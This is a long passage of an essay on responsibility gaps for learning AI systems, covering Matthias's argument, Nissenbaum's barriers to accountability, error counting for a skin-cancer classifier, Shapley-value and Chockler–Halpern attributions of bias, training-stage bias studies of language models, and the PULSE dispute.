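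A machine that keeps learning after the sale has no fixed specification. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the wait. He also thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he argues that society faces a "responsibility gap".

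In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly warn of their dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it matters a great deal to the excuse. A manufacturer that can't predict what a lift will learn can still limit what it may do. For example, it could let the lift experiment freely as long as it answers every call within five minutes. The lift would still make mistakes, but it would not leave anyone stranded for half an hour.

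Matthias also argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors. But we use this sort of knowledge to decide whether selling a product was reasonable, even though the manufacturer can't predict from it who will be left waiting.

His argument is also weaker for systems that stop learning before release. A developer can train the skin-cancer program, freeze its weights and test the same version that the hospital will use. Even if nobody can read the reasons for a diagnosis from those weights, anyone with suitable photographs can measure how often the program is wrong.

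Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), sort the replies to Matthias into three strategies. One strategy is to argue that somebody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, as when we trace blame to the decision to deploy. Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the gap* (2025), makes the related argument that the gap reduces to familiar problems about collective agency and large numbers of contributors, in which case it would not be unique to learning machines.

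The next strategy is to accept that nobody is responsible and treat the harm as an accident. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. One of Matthias's own examples gives this some support. A technician on Earth controls a Mars vehicle using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle is lost in a sandstorm, and nobody is to blame. The comparison is less reassuring when the person harmed is a patient who never agreed to the risk.

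The remaining strategy is to revise the conditions of responsibility. *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, for instance, proposes that when nobody seems responsible, we should allocate responsibility according to people's prior control and the personal benefits they expected. This would often make the developer or the deployer responsible, though it would be questionable to call this "blame" if neither had done anything wrong.

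Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps to an older disagreement about what responsibility is. Some philosophers think that facts such as control make a person responsible, regardless of how anyone feels. Others, following Peter Strawson, think that our practices of resentment, blame and gratitude determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who held the second view and also believed in the gap. Whether there is a gap therefore depends partly on what responsibility is, so discoveries about neural networks could not settle the question alone.

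Recent work has extended the debate to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a responsibility gap arises because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does, but blame doesn't require complete control. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent may keep running after its owner has died, or that its controllers may hide behind anonymous shell companies. In the shell company case, somebody may well be to blame but be hard to find.

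*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) classes Matthias among the "fatalists", who think that the gap is irresolvable. That seems too strong, because he ends his paper by calling for a way to address the gap, in both moral practice and legislation. He also told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Four barriers to accountability

A developer's lack of control can be real, but it can also be an impression created by the way companies make and sell software. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for harm caused by computers: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues revised the account in 2022 for systems that learn from data.

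The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find the one at fault. Learning systems have made this worse. A small company may take a large company's trained model, adjust it with data from a third party and sell the result to a hospital. If the program then fails on patients with dark skin, the fault could lie with any of them or with several. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address. Developers could, for example, audit each stage separately instead of waiting to test the finished product.

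Using the computer as a scapegoat means blaming the machine for what people did with it. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helps cause the harm but has no intentions. More capable systems make better scapegoats. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which people blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed humans. It suggests that a system that explains its decisions may attract even more blame, drawing attention away from its developers. Some critics call the deliberate use of this effect "agency laundering".

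Ownership without liability means claiming strong property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. A company may cite trade secrets when auditors ask to inspect its system, yet have users accept terms of service that deny liability. This barrier to accountability lets the company benefit from owning the system without bearing the losses when it fails, and it doesn't depend on any claim about control.

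"Bugs" bear most directly on the distinction between exogenous and endogenous factors. Nissenbaum noticed that people spoke of software errors as "natural hazards of any substantial system". This treats a programmer's mistake as an exogenous event, like the weather, that nobody has to answer for.

Some errors are unavoidable given the current state of the art, but once a tool exists that catches a certain kind of error, leaving that error in a program begins to look careless. Cooper and colleagues add that the opposite can also happen, since learning systems have brought new errors that experts readily describe as part of how the technology works. Experts even distrust a classifier that makes no mistakes on its training examples, because it may have fitted the quirks of those examples and may do worse on new ones.

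People's demands also affect what they accept as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have treated unfair results as an unavoidable product of historical data, but many instead developed training methods meant to cope with biased data. A developer who ignores those methods today has a weaker excuse than one who worked before they existed.

Even where some errors are unavoidable, developers often choose which kind to accept. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. He thinks that they could not have done better and should not be blamed if everyone knows the program's limits. That may be right, but it justifies their choice without showing that the false alarms were outside their control.

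### Errors within and beyond 94 per cent

In the example from Cooper and colleagues, tests lead the developers to expect that the skin-cancer program will be 94 per cent accurate, so it should misdiagnose about 60 of every 1,000 patients. If it does, the developers can say that it is performing exactly as expected. If accuracy falls well below 94 per cent, they may call this a bug, although the true cause may be negligence, or patients who differ from those in the training data.

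We can often tell bad luck from a real fall in performance. If each diagnosis has an independent 6 per cent chance of being wrong, the standard deviation of the number of errors, which measures how far the total typically strays from 60, is

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.94 \times 0.06} \approx 7.5.$$

Chance alone will usually produce between 45 and 75 errors, so a total of 68 is unremarkable. A total of 100 is more than five standard deviations above the expected number, so anyone who was counting errors would have known that something had changed.

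A fall in accuracy is harder to detect with fewer patients. Ten errors among 100 patients is the same error rate as 100 among 1,000, but a program that is still 94 per cent accurate would make ten or more errors in 100 patients about 8 per cent of the time. A developer who did nothing after those ten errors might have a reasonable excuse, but it would no longer hold after 100 errors among 1,000 patients. Counting errors also requires confirmed diagnoses, which may come late for cancers the program missed, because doctors have less reason to biopsy a patient it has cleared.

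Someone therefore has to arrange the checking in advance. Sattlegger and colleagues draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who holds that responsibility for a result includes checking from time to time that the process meant to produce it still works, and changing the process if it doesn't. The hospital has the biopsy results, while the developer may be able to compare many hospitals. If they never agreed who would do the counting, each can truthfully say it lacked the information to notice the fall, but both could have arranged to get it.

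The developer must also justify the 60 expected errors. Cooper and colleagues object to treating a margin of error as a fixed property of the system when it results from human decisions. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 patients have light skin and the program is right for 96 per cent of them, but it is right for only 76 per cent of the 100 with dark skin. It makes 36 errors in the first group and 24 in the second, which gives the expected total of 60. The overall figure hides this difference, and it can also hide the fact that a program is useless. If 60 of the patients have cancer, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is 94 per cent accurate.

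Even so, releasing the imperfect program may well have been right if the hospital's doctors would have got 80 patients wrong and the program's errors are no more serious or unfairly distributed than theirs. The developers would then not be to blame for the errors, even though they had expected about 60 of them.

### What a blameless developer still owes

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that patients who receive a wrong diagnosis are entitled to an answer from the developer, even if the developer was not at fault. He returns to Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child despite taking every reasonable care. It would be callous of the driver to tell the child's parents that the death was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault.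 He calls this "strict moral answerability".

The driver may have to explain what happened, assure the parents that he took care, or apologise. For Kiener, the driver can say as part of his answer that the accident was beyond his control, but this doesn't release him from having to answer. A blameless developer could likewise explain how it tested the program and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

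Kiener extends this to harms with many contributors. In one of his examples, Carol's software for a self-driving car sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds up. Dan has fitted the car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, as do testers, regulators and others who made small contributions. He sees an "abundance" of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap.

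Kiener acknowledges that he has no conclusive argument for this form of responsibility, and that most philosophers don't recognise it. A practical drawback is that a patient entitled to demand an answer from two hundred people could easily fail to get a satisfactory one from any of them. It would probably help if the developer or the hospital had to answer on behalf of the rest. Kiener's book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025) also considers "taking responsibility" as a power that people can exercise. According to Lima and colleagues, some makers of self-driving cars have pledged to bear responsibility for any accidents their cars cause.

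The duty to repair depends on what the developer can do now. A developer that was blameless when the new camera caused its program to fail would become reckless if it learned of the fault and kept selling the program unchanged. Goetze holds that developers are morally entangled with their systems even when they are not to blame. Grodzinsky and colleagues accept that this fits some cases, but warn that developers who failed to anticipate problems before release bear a more direct responsibility. Those developers would understate what they did if they apologized only for being "entangled."

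A further problem is who should pay compensation. Matthias notes that society often spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Cooper and colleagues prefer strict liability for those best placed to prevent the harm, who would have to pay even without proof of fault. Patients would then not need to find out which of the many people involved was at fault, and developers would have a reason to take extra care.

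Requiring developers to compensate patients for every error could also discourage some useful programs. Suppose the skin-cancer program misdiagnoses 60 patients where doctors would have misdiagnosed 80. If the developer must compensate all 60, while doctors pay only for negligent errors, the hospital may find it cheaper to keep the doctors, and 20 more patients will be misdiagnosed. A public compensation fund, or the same rule for doctors and developers, would avoid this. But a fund would give developers less reason to improve the program unless their contributions depended on their errors.

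## Can the developer's share of a biased outcome be measured?

A compensation fund that charged developers for their errors would have to decide which errors were theirs. If a program's bias comes partly from its training data and partly from its design, a number for each part would help. Researchers have tried to measure these parts by running an experiment on engineers, applying a formula from game theory, and testing language models after each stage of training. The results depend heavily on what the researchers chose to hold fixed or compare.

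### An experiment on 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in its training data, 8.2 million predictions in all. These people had taken a standardised OECD test of adult skills, so the researchers could compare the predictions with real scores. They also had the programs score candidates who were identical except for gender.

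The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Training data | Help given to the engineers |
|---|---|
| Biased (an unrepresentative sample of people) | None |
| Better (no such sampling problem) | None |
| Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased | The reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

Within each group, they also randomly varied the engineers' incentives to perform well.

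Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But one third of the benefit of better data came from how it changed the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with better data worked more hours and responded more strongly to incentives, apparently because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

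This is some evidence about how much control engineers had. They could remove part of the bias without changing the data, so the data did not fully determine the outcome. But most of them failed to do so even with instructions, which makes it harder to call any one of them unusually careless. Some of the error was also outside any individual engineer's control, and only whoever puts the team together could reduce it. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

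### Why the engineers' effort is hard to separate from the data

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that each hour of work removes 3 points of error with poor data and 5 points with better data, and that engineers work 10 hours with poor data and 12 with better data. The total error removed is then:

| | 10 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | 30 | 36 |
| Better data | 50 | 60 |

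Better data and two more hours of effort together raise the total by 30 points, from 30 to 60. If we improve the data first and then add the hours, the data account for 20 points and the hours for 10, so effort's share is one third. If we add the hours first, they account for 6 points and the data for 24, so effort's share is one fifth. The 4-point difference appears only when better data and longer hours are combined, and the table gives no basis for crediting it to one or the other.

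It is also unclear whether to credit the extra hours to the engineers or the researchers. The engineers chose to work them, but they did so because the researchers had given them better data. An employer who blames programmers for low effort may have caused some of it by giving them poor data.

The experiment also can't show who is responsible for choosing biased data, because the researchers assigned the data at random, as they had to do to measure its effect. But a company that builds a hiring program usually picks its own data, or at least agrees to use what a client supplies. If it picked the data carelessly, it could be responsible for nearly all of the bias even though the data caused most of it. Cowgill and colleagues present their study as a test of two theories, biased data and biased programmers, but an unprejudiced programmer can choose biased data out of carelessness.

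Since all the engineers had to predict the same test score, the experiment provides no evidence about label choice either. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their results may be specific to their setting.

### Dividing performance between algorithm and data

Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, start from the dispute over the blurred picture of Obama. They propose to settle such disputes with the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players achieves together. We imagine the players joining one at a time, credit each with the change that occurs on joining, and average over all possible orders. For player $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ players, the result is

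$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is what the players in $S$ achieve without the others. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$.

Yona and colleagues treat each training example as a player and add the algorithm as one more. We can leave out a photograph and see what happens, but without any algorithm there would be no program to test. They therefore compare the developer's algorithm $A$ with a benchmark algorithm $B$, such as an existing off-the-shelf method. If $v_A(S)$ and $v_B(S)$ are the performance of the two algorithms after training on the examples in $S$, the algorithm's share is

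$$\varphi_A = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}\,\bigl[v_A(S) - v_B(S)\bigr].$$

We pick a size between 0 and $n$ at random, pick a random set of examples of that size, train both algorithms on it and measure the difference in their performance. The algorithm's share is the average difference.

Yona and colleagues call this method Extended Shapley and prove that it is the only one that meets five conditions. The shares of the algorithm and the examples must add up to the final performance. An example that never affects performance gets a share of zero, as does an algorithm identical to the benchmark. Examples with identical effects get equal shares. An algorithm with the same effect as an example gets the same share as that example. When a performance measure is the sum of two others, each share is the sum of the shares under those two.

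The algorithm's share can differ from what we would expect from comparing the finished programs. In one test, Yona and colleagues predicted ovarian cancer with a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) and used logistic regression, a simpler standard method, as the benchmark. When both were trained on all 1,000 people, logistic regression was more accurate, at 71.9 per cent against 69.0. The random forest still got a positive share because it did better on smaller datasets. That may be a sensible way to give credit for designing an algorithm, but it is an odd way to account for harm, since patients encounter only the finished program and are not affected by how the algorithm performs with less data.

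### The gap between white men and black women

For their fairness experiment, Yona and colleagues trained a program to tell men from women using 1,000 photographs, of which 21 per cent showed women and 5 per cent showed black people. They tested it on 800 photographs from a collection designed to be balanced by sex and skin colour. The program was 94 per cent accurate overall, but 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for black women. They defined "equity" as 100 minus the largest accuracy gap between groups, which gave the program a score of 77.1, and chose a perfectly fair benchmark with a score of 100. Extended Shapley assigned 22.1 of the missing 22.9 points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

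This result follows from how the formula defines the two shares, so although it seems to refute LeCun's view that systems are biased when data are biased, it doesn't. Since the benchmark has no gap whatever data it gets, the algorithm's share is the algorithm's own average gap over all the sets of photographs. The data's share is the difference between that average and the final gap. All these sets come from the same 1,000 photographs, so on average they contain the same share of women, 21 per cent. The calculation therefore doesn't compare the unbalanced photographs with a balanced collection, which is the comparison that people who blame the data have in mind.

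The shares of individual photographs suggest that the mix did matter. Photographs of black women had the highest shares, while photographs of men made equity worse. These effects largely cancelled out in the total for the data.

The program also used a network, already trained on more than 200,000 other faces, to turn each photograph into 128 numbers. Extended Shapley holds that network fixed, so it would attribute any bias the network had learned from those faces to the algorithm. Label choice is similarly hard to assign to either the data or the algorithm, for example when a developer uses the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they are.

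### Choosing the benchmark and the measure

The algorithm's share would have been much smaller with a less demanding benchmark. If the benchmark had been an ordinary commercial program with a gap of 20 points on every set of photographs, the algorithm's share would have been only 22.1 − 20 = 2.1 points. If the benchmark had been the algorithm itself, its share would have been zero.

The benchmark works much like a standard of conduct. If the benchmark is perfect fairness, we hold the developer responsible for every shortfall, even if nobody knows how to do better. If it is the usual industry method, we excuse the developer for any gap that its competitors' programs share. We can defend either choice, but only by arguing about what developers ought to achieve.

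Yona and colleagues suggest that their perfectly fair benchmark could be a program that gives the same answer for every face. This doesn't work for telling men from women, because a program that always answers "man" is right about every man and wrong about every woman. A coin toss would be fair by their measure, since it is right about half the people in each group on average, but it would be too inaccurate to use.

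In a footnote, they acknowledge that measuring only equity assumes equity is desirable whatever happens to accuracy. If reducing the gap always made the program less accurate overall, they would expect the algorithm to get less of the responsibility under a measure that combined equity and accuracy. Choosing which quantity to divide is therefore also a value judgment.

### Who pays for mislabelled data?

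Another of their experiments uses an artificial population of three groups, one of which is mislabelled in the training data but correctly labelled in the test data. The benchmark can only draw a single straight line between the two classes, so it can't fit the wrong labels and classifies everyone in the test data correctly. The developer's more flexible algorithm can use two lines, so it learns the wrong labels. When the mislabelled group is a fifth of the population, it classifies only 80 per cent of the test data correctly.

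We would attribute the whole loss of 20 percentage points to the developer's choice of algorithm if we looked only at the algorithms, and to the wrong labels if we looked only at the data. Extended Shapley divides the loss between the two, so the algorithm's share is less than 20 points.

If each group counts as a single contributor, the two algorithms perform differently only when they train on all three groups. That case has a weight of 1/4 in the formula, so the formula assigns 5 points of the loss to the algorithm. By the same reasoning, it assigns 5 points to each of the three groups, including the two with correct labels. The loss did depend on every group, because the flexible algorithm would have matched the benchmark if any one of them had been missing. But only one group had incorrect labels, and identifying it requires a standard of correctness from outside the formula.

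### Half the responsibility, or all of it?

Suppose a program fails black women because of a flaw in its data and a flaw in its design, and fixing either would have prevented the failure. Anna's lead in the hiring example likewise depended on both the formula and the difference in internships. To find the Shapley shares, we introduce the flaws one at a time. All of the harm occurs when we add the second flaw. Each flaw comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/2.

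Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, would instead give each flaw a degree of responsibility of 1. They define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes we would have to make before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result by switching sides. No other change is needed, so $k = 0$ and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five supporters would have to switch before a sixth could reverse the result, so $k = 5$ and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

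In our example, fixing the data is enough to prevent the harm, so $k = 0$ for the data flaw, and the same is true of the design flaw. If either flaw could cause the harm by itself, we would have to remove the design flaw before fixing the data made any difference, so $k$ would be 1 and each flaw would get 1/2.

| Case | Shapley share of each | Total | Degree of responsibility of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
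| Harm needs both flaws | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either flaw is enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Supporters in a 6–5 win | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Supporters in an 11–0 win | 1/11 | 1 | 1/6 | 11/6 |

Shapley shares always add up to 1 here because they divide a single outcome. Chockler and Halpern measure separately how close each cause came to being decisive, so their numbers need not add up to any fixed total. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

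The difference matters when a developer says that only half of the harm was its doing. If the harm required both flaws, the developer is right about its Shapley share, but it could have prevented all of the harm by fixing the design. If either flaw was enough, fixing the design alone would have prevented none of it. The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case applies.

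Shapley shares work better for dividing a bill. If the developer and the data supplier each had a degree of responsibility of 1 and paid that fraction of the losses, the victims would collect twice what they lost. Chockler and Halpern also admit that their measure can miss something about shared responsibility, because it gives a degree of 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the winner's supporters in a 100–99 election, though the latter may well feel less responsible. They mention that Halpern was working on a definition that used the Shapley value to distinguish such cases.

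### Which stage of training produced the bias?

Developers build language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Preference tuning then makes it more likely to give the kind of answer that people or other programs prefer. Some models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Often one company does the pretraining and another does the later training, so finding the stage at which a bias arose can help identify who introduced it.

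In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two sets of instructions. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

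Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well models fall into groups, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. This supports the conclusion that pretraining mattered more, but 0.104 is still a weak grouping, and the score doesn't show what percentage of the bias pretraining caused. The two bases also have different architectures, which may account for some of the apparent effect of pretraining.

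*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference tuning, built on two base models, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. Mitigating this difference took about 100,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers who choose a base model are choosing values as well as performance. If so, a developer can't treat an inherited bias as wholly outside its control, although it may have had few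 base models to choose from.

Later training can also have large effects. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same Llama-3 base model on each of two popular datasets and asked the resulting models about immigration. The average probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 with one dataset and by only 0.01 with the other. Standard preference tuning then changed the models' values little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. It had a larger effect when those answers differed more. The study deliberately left out pretraining, so its results don't conflict with those of Itzhak and colleagues.

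Two studies tested the same model, OLMo 3 7B, after each stage of training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave it 4,442 requests with many acceptable answers, such as choosing a random popular butterfly, and counted how many got the same answer at least 20 times out of 30. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had it write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender.

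| After this stage | Requests with a repeated answer (Vo and colleagues) | Odds of a female character, relative to pretraining (Gadhia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 17.8% | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.8% | 2.31 |
| Preference tuning | 46.2% | 2.77 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 3.14 |

Most of the repetition seems to come from later training. But many of the favourite answers changed when Vo and colleagues put the same requests in everyday scenarios. After pretraining, only 9.8 per cent of requests had a favourite answer that held up in these scenarios, rising to only 12.6 per cent by the end of training. So pretraining accounts for most of the stable preferences, and later training for most of those that depend on wording. A preference for naming the monarch butterfly is not an injustice, and the study did not measure social bias directly.

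The odds of a female character were 3.14 times as high as after pretraining, an increase that would turn an even chance into a 76 per cent chance. In the fine-tuning data, words for women were only 7.7 per cent more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither fact explains the increase. Vo and colleagues searched the fine-tuning data for the sources of 1,590 biased answers and could trace only a small fraction to a single example. Someone who says that the bias "came from the data" may therefore be right without being able to identify the data responsible.

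Some of the change after fine-tuning, the first step in the table, may be due to the prompts. A pretrained model can't reliably follow instructions, so both studies had to prompt it differently from the later versions.

The same training stage can make a model both better and more biased. In a hiring study, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that age bias in an OLMo model grew significantly during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. Fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in the effect of candidates' skills and experience on the model's decisions. Undoing that stage would also undo the improvement, though fine-tuning on different examples might have kept the improvement and avoided the bias. The paper cautions against inferring too much from a single model.

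The effect of a training stage also depends on its data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that one version of OLMo acquired a bias towards harmless options during preference tuning, while a sibling model went through the same sequence of stages without acquiring it. The first model was tuned on rankings of an assistant's replies in conversation, and the sibling on rankings of the quality of reasoning. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, argues that we still lack studies that quantitatively connect imbalances in data to bias across the whole process.

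Even a perfect division of a bias between training stages would establish who is responsible only if different parties controlled those stages. The Allen Institute for AI developed OLMo 3 and released its models for every stage, so attributing a bias to pretraining instead of fine-tuning wouldn't shift responsibility to another organisation. The division would matter more if a small company had fine-tuned somebody else's model, though the company would still have to answer for choosing that model.

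### From a causal share to blame

To calculate the degree of blame, which was 1/10 for each of Halpern's ten marksmen, we list the situations that the person considered possible before acting, multiply the degree of responsibility in each by its probability, and add the results:

$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,\text{dr}(s),$$

where $\text{dr}(s)$ is the degree of responsibility in situation $s$.

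Suppose a developer's design causes harm only if the training photographs are unbalanced, and the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are. Its degree of responsibility is 1 if they are unbalanced and 0 if they aren't, so its degree of blame is 0.1. But if a routine check would have shown that the photographs were unbalanced, we could instead use the probability that the developer should have assigned, which is 1, and its degree of blame would be 1. Both calculations involve the same program, data and harm, so we couldn't choose between them by measuring causal shares.

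Even the degree of blame does not measure moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. Their example is Harry Truman, who was partly responsible for the deaths from the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, we would have to consider what else he could have done and what would have happened then. We would have to consider the same things to judge a developer that releases a biased program, as the skin-cancer example showed.

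Causal measurements are more useful for testing particular excuses. If a developer says that its data made the bias unavoidable, we can train other designs on the same data. If one removes most of the gap without major drawbacks, most of the bias was avoidable, although we would still need to ask whether the developer should have known about that design. If every reasonable design leaves the same gap, the developer has a good defence of its design, though not necessarily of its other choices.

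A small causal share is also a poor defence for a developer that knew about the problem. Suppose its design accounts for a tenth of a harmful gap and a supplier's data for the rest. If the developer saw the gap in its own tests and could easily have delayed the release, it may be fully to blame for the harm that followed. The supplier may be fully to blame too, if it knowingly misdescribed the data, because one party's fault doesn't reduce the other's.

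The compensation fund could still use Shapley shares to decide how much the developer and the supplier should each pay. But it would first have to choose a benchmark, and the two would probably want different ones.

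## Why do critics say that blaming biased data shifts accountability?

PULSE, the tool that turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man, looks for a new, sharp face that would match the picture if blurred, because it can't recover the detail that blurring destroys. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can … tell us about AI bias* (2020), the faces come from StyleGAN, a face generator made by the chip company NVIDIA. Many faces match any one blurred picture, but PULSE also returned white-looking faces for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

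PULSE's creators said that it had probably inherited the bias from StyleGAN's training data, though other factors might have contributed. Yann LeCun was less tentative, tweeting on 21 June 2020 that everyone came out white because StyleGAN had learned from a collection of mostly white faces. Timnit Gebru replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," and referred him to a tutorial she had co-taught on the subject.

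The online magazine The Gradient collected the exchange, and LeCun's later tweets make his position look more moderate than his first. He said that if he had thought data were the sole source of bias, he would have written that systems are biased "only" when data are biased. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. But he thought data had become the main cause. Engineers used to design the features a program looked for, and their assumptions shaped those features. Modern networks mostly learn their own features from raw inputs, which leaves less room for that kind of bias. As a remedy, he suggested showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training.

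So LeCun and Gebru agreed that data can cause bias and that other things can too. They disagreed about emphasis, and the computer scientist Charles Isbell explained why emphasis might matter. He objected that LeCun's framing "moves responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm". We can set out this objection in four steps:

1. Somebody collects, selects and labels the data.
2. The design of a system affects how much a flaw in the data harms people.
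3. Calling the flaw external hides the choices that people made about the data and the design.
4. Scrutiny therefore moves from the builders to society, to the workers who labelled the data, or to "the algorithm".

### Who made the data?

*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) describes data collection and labelling as inherently social and political, and argues that bias affects a dataset's categories as well as its individual records. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, want researchers to look beyond "bias" to power, including the labour conditions under which people produce data. Those conditions matter when a company blames its annotators, because people paid to label photographs often work from a client's categories and instructions, and may have had less choice than the client.

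The developer of a tool may not have made the data behind it. PULSE's creators chose to use StyleGAN but did not assemble its training photographs, and they may have had few good alternatives. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, point out that the standard collections for training face generators had no race labels, while collections with labels were often too small. A shortage of alternatives can reduce a developer's blame for relying on a poor dataset, but it would not explain releasing a tool without trying it on a range of faces. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the failure to test for this was "astounding".

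### How much does the design matter?

The artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model as PULSE and the same blurred picture of Obama, but got more varied faces by starting the search from different random points. This suggested that PULSE's search method was partly to blame, though he warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested the idea on pictures of cats and dogs. They trained a generator on 80 per cent dogs and 20 per cent cats, then used PULSE to sharpen blurred pictures of both. It turned 80 per cent of the cats into dogs, but only 2 per cent of the dogs into cats. When they reversed the proportions, it turned 98 per cent of the dogs into cats and 1 per cent of the cats into dogs. This reversal matched LeCun's prediction about training on data from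 Senegal. But with the same unbalanced generator, a different method, posterior sampling, made roughly as many errors on cats as on dogs. Posterior sampling picks at random among the possible originals, giving likelier ones a higher chance, whereas PULSE looks for a single best match.

A simplified case shows why the method matters. Suppose we have blurred pictures of 800 dogs and 200 cats, and the blur is so heavy that it gives no clue to the species. We could use any of three rules, with these results on average:

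| Rule | Cats shown as dogs | Dogs shown as cats | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the commoner animal | 200 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 80% |
| Show a dog 80% of the time | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 68% |
| Show a dog half the time | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 50% |

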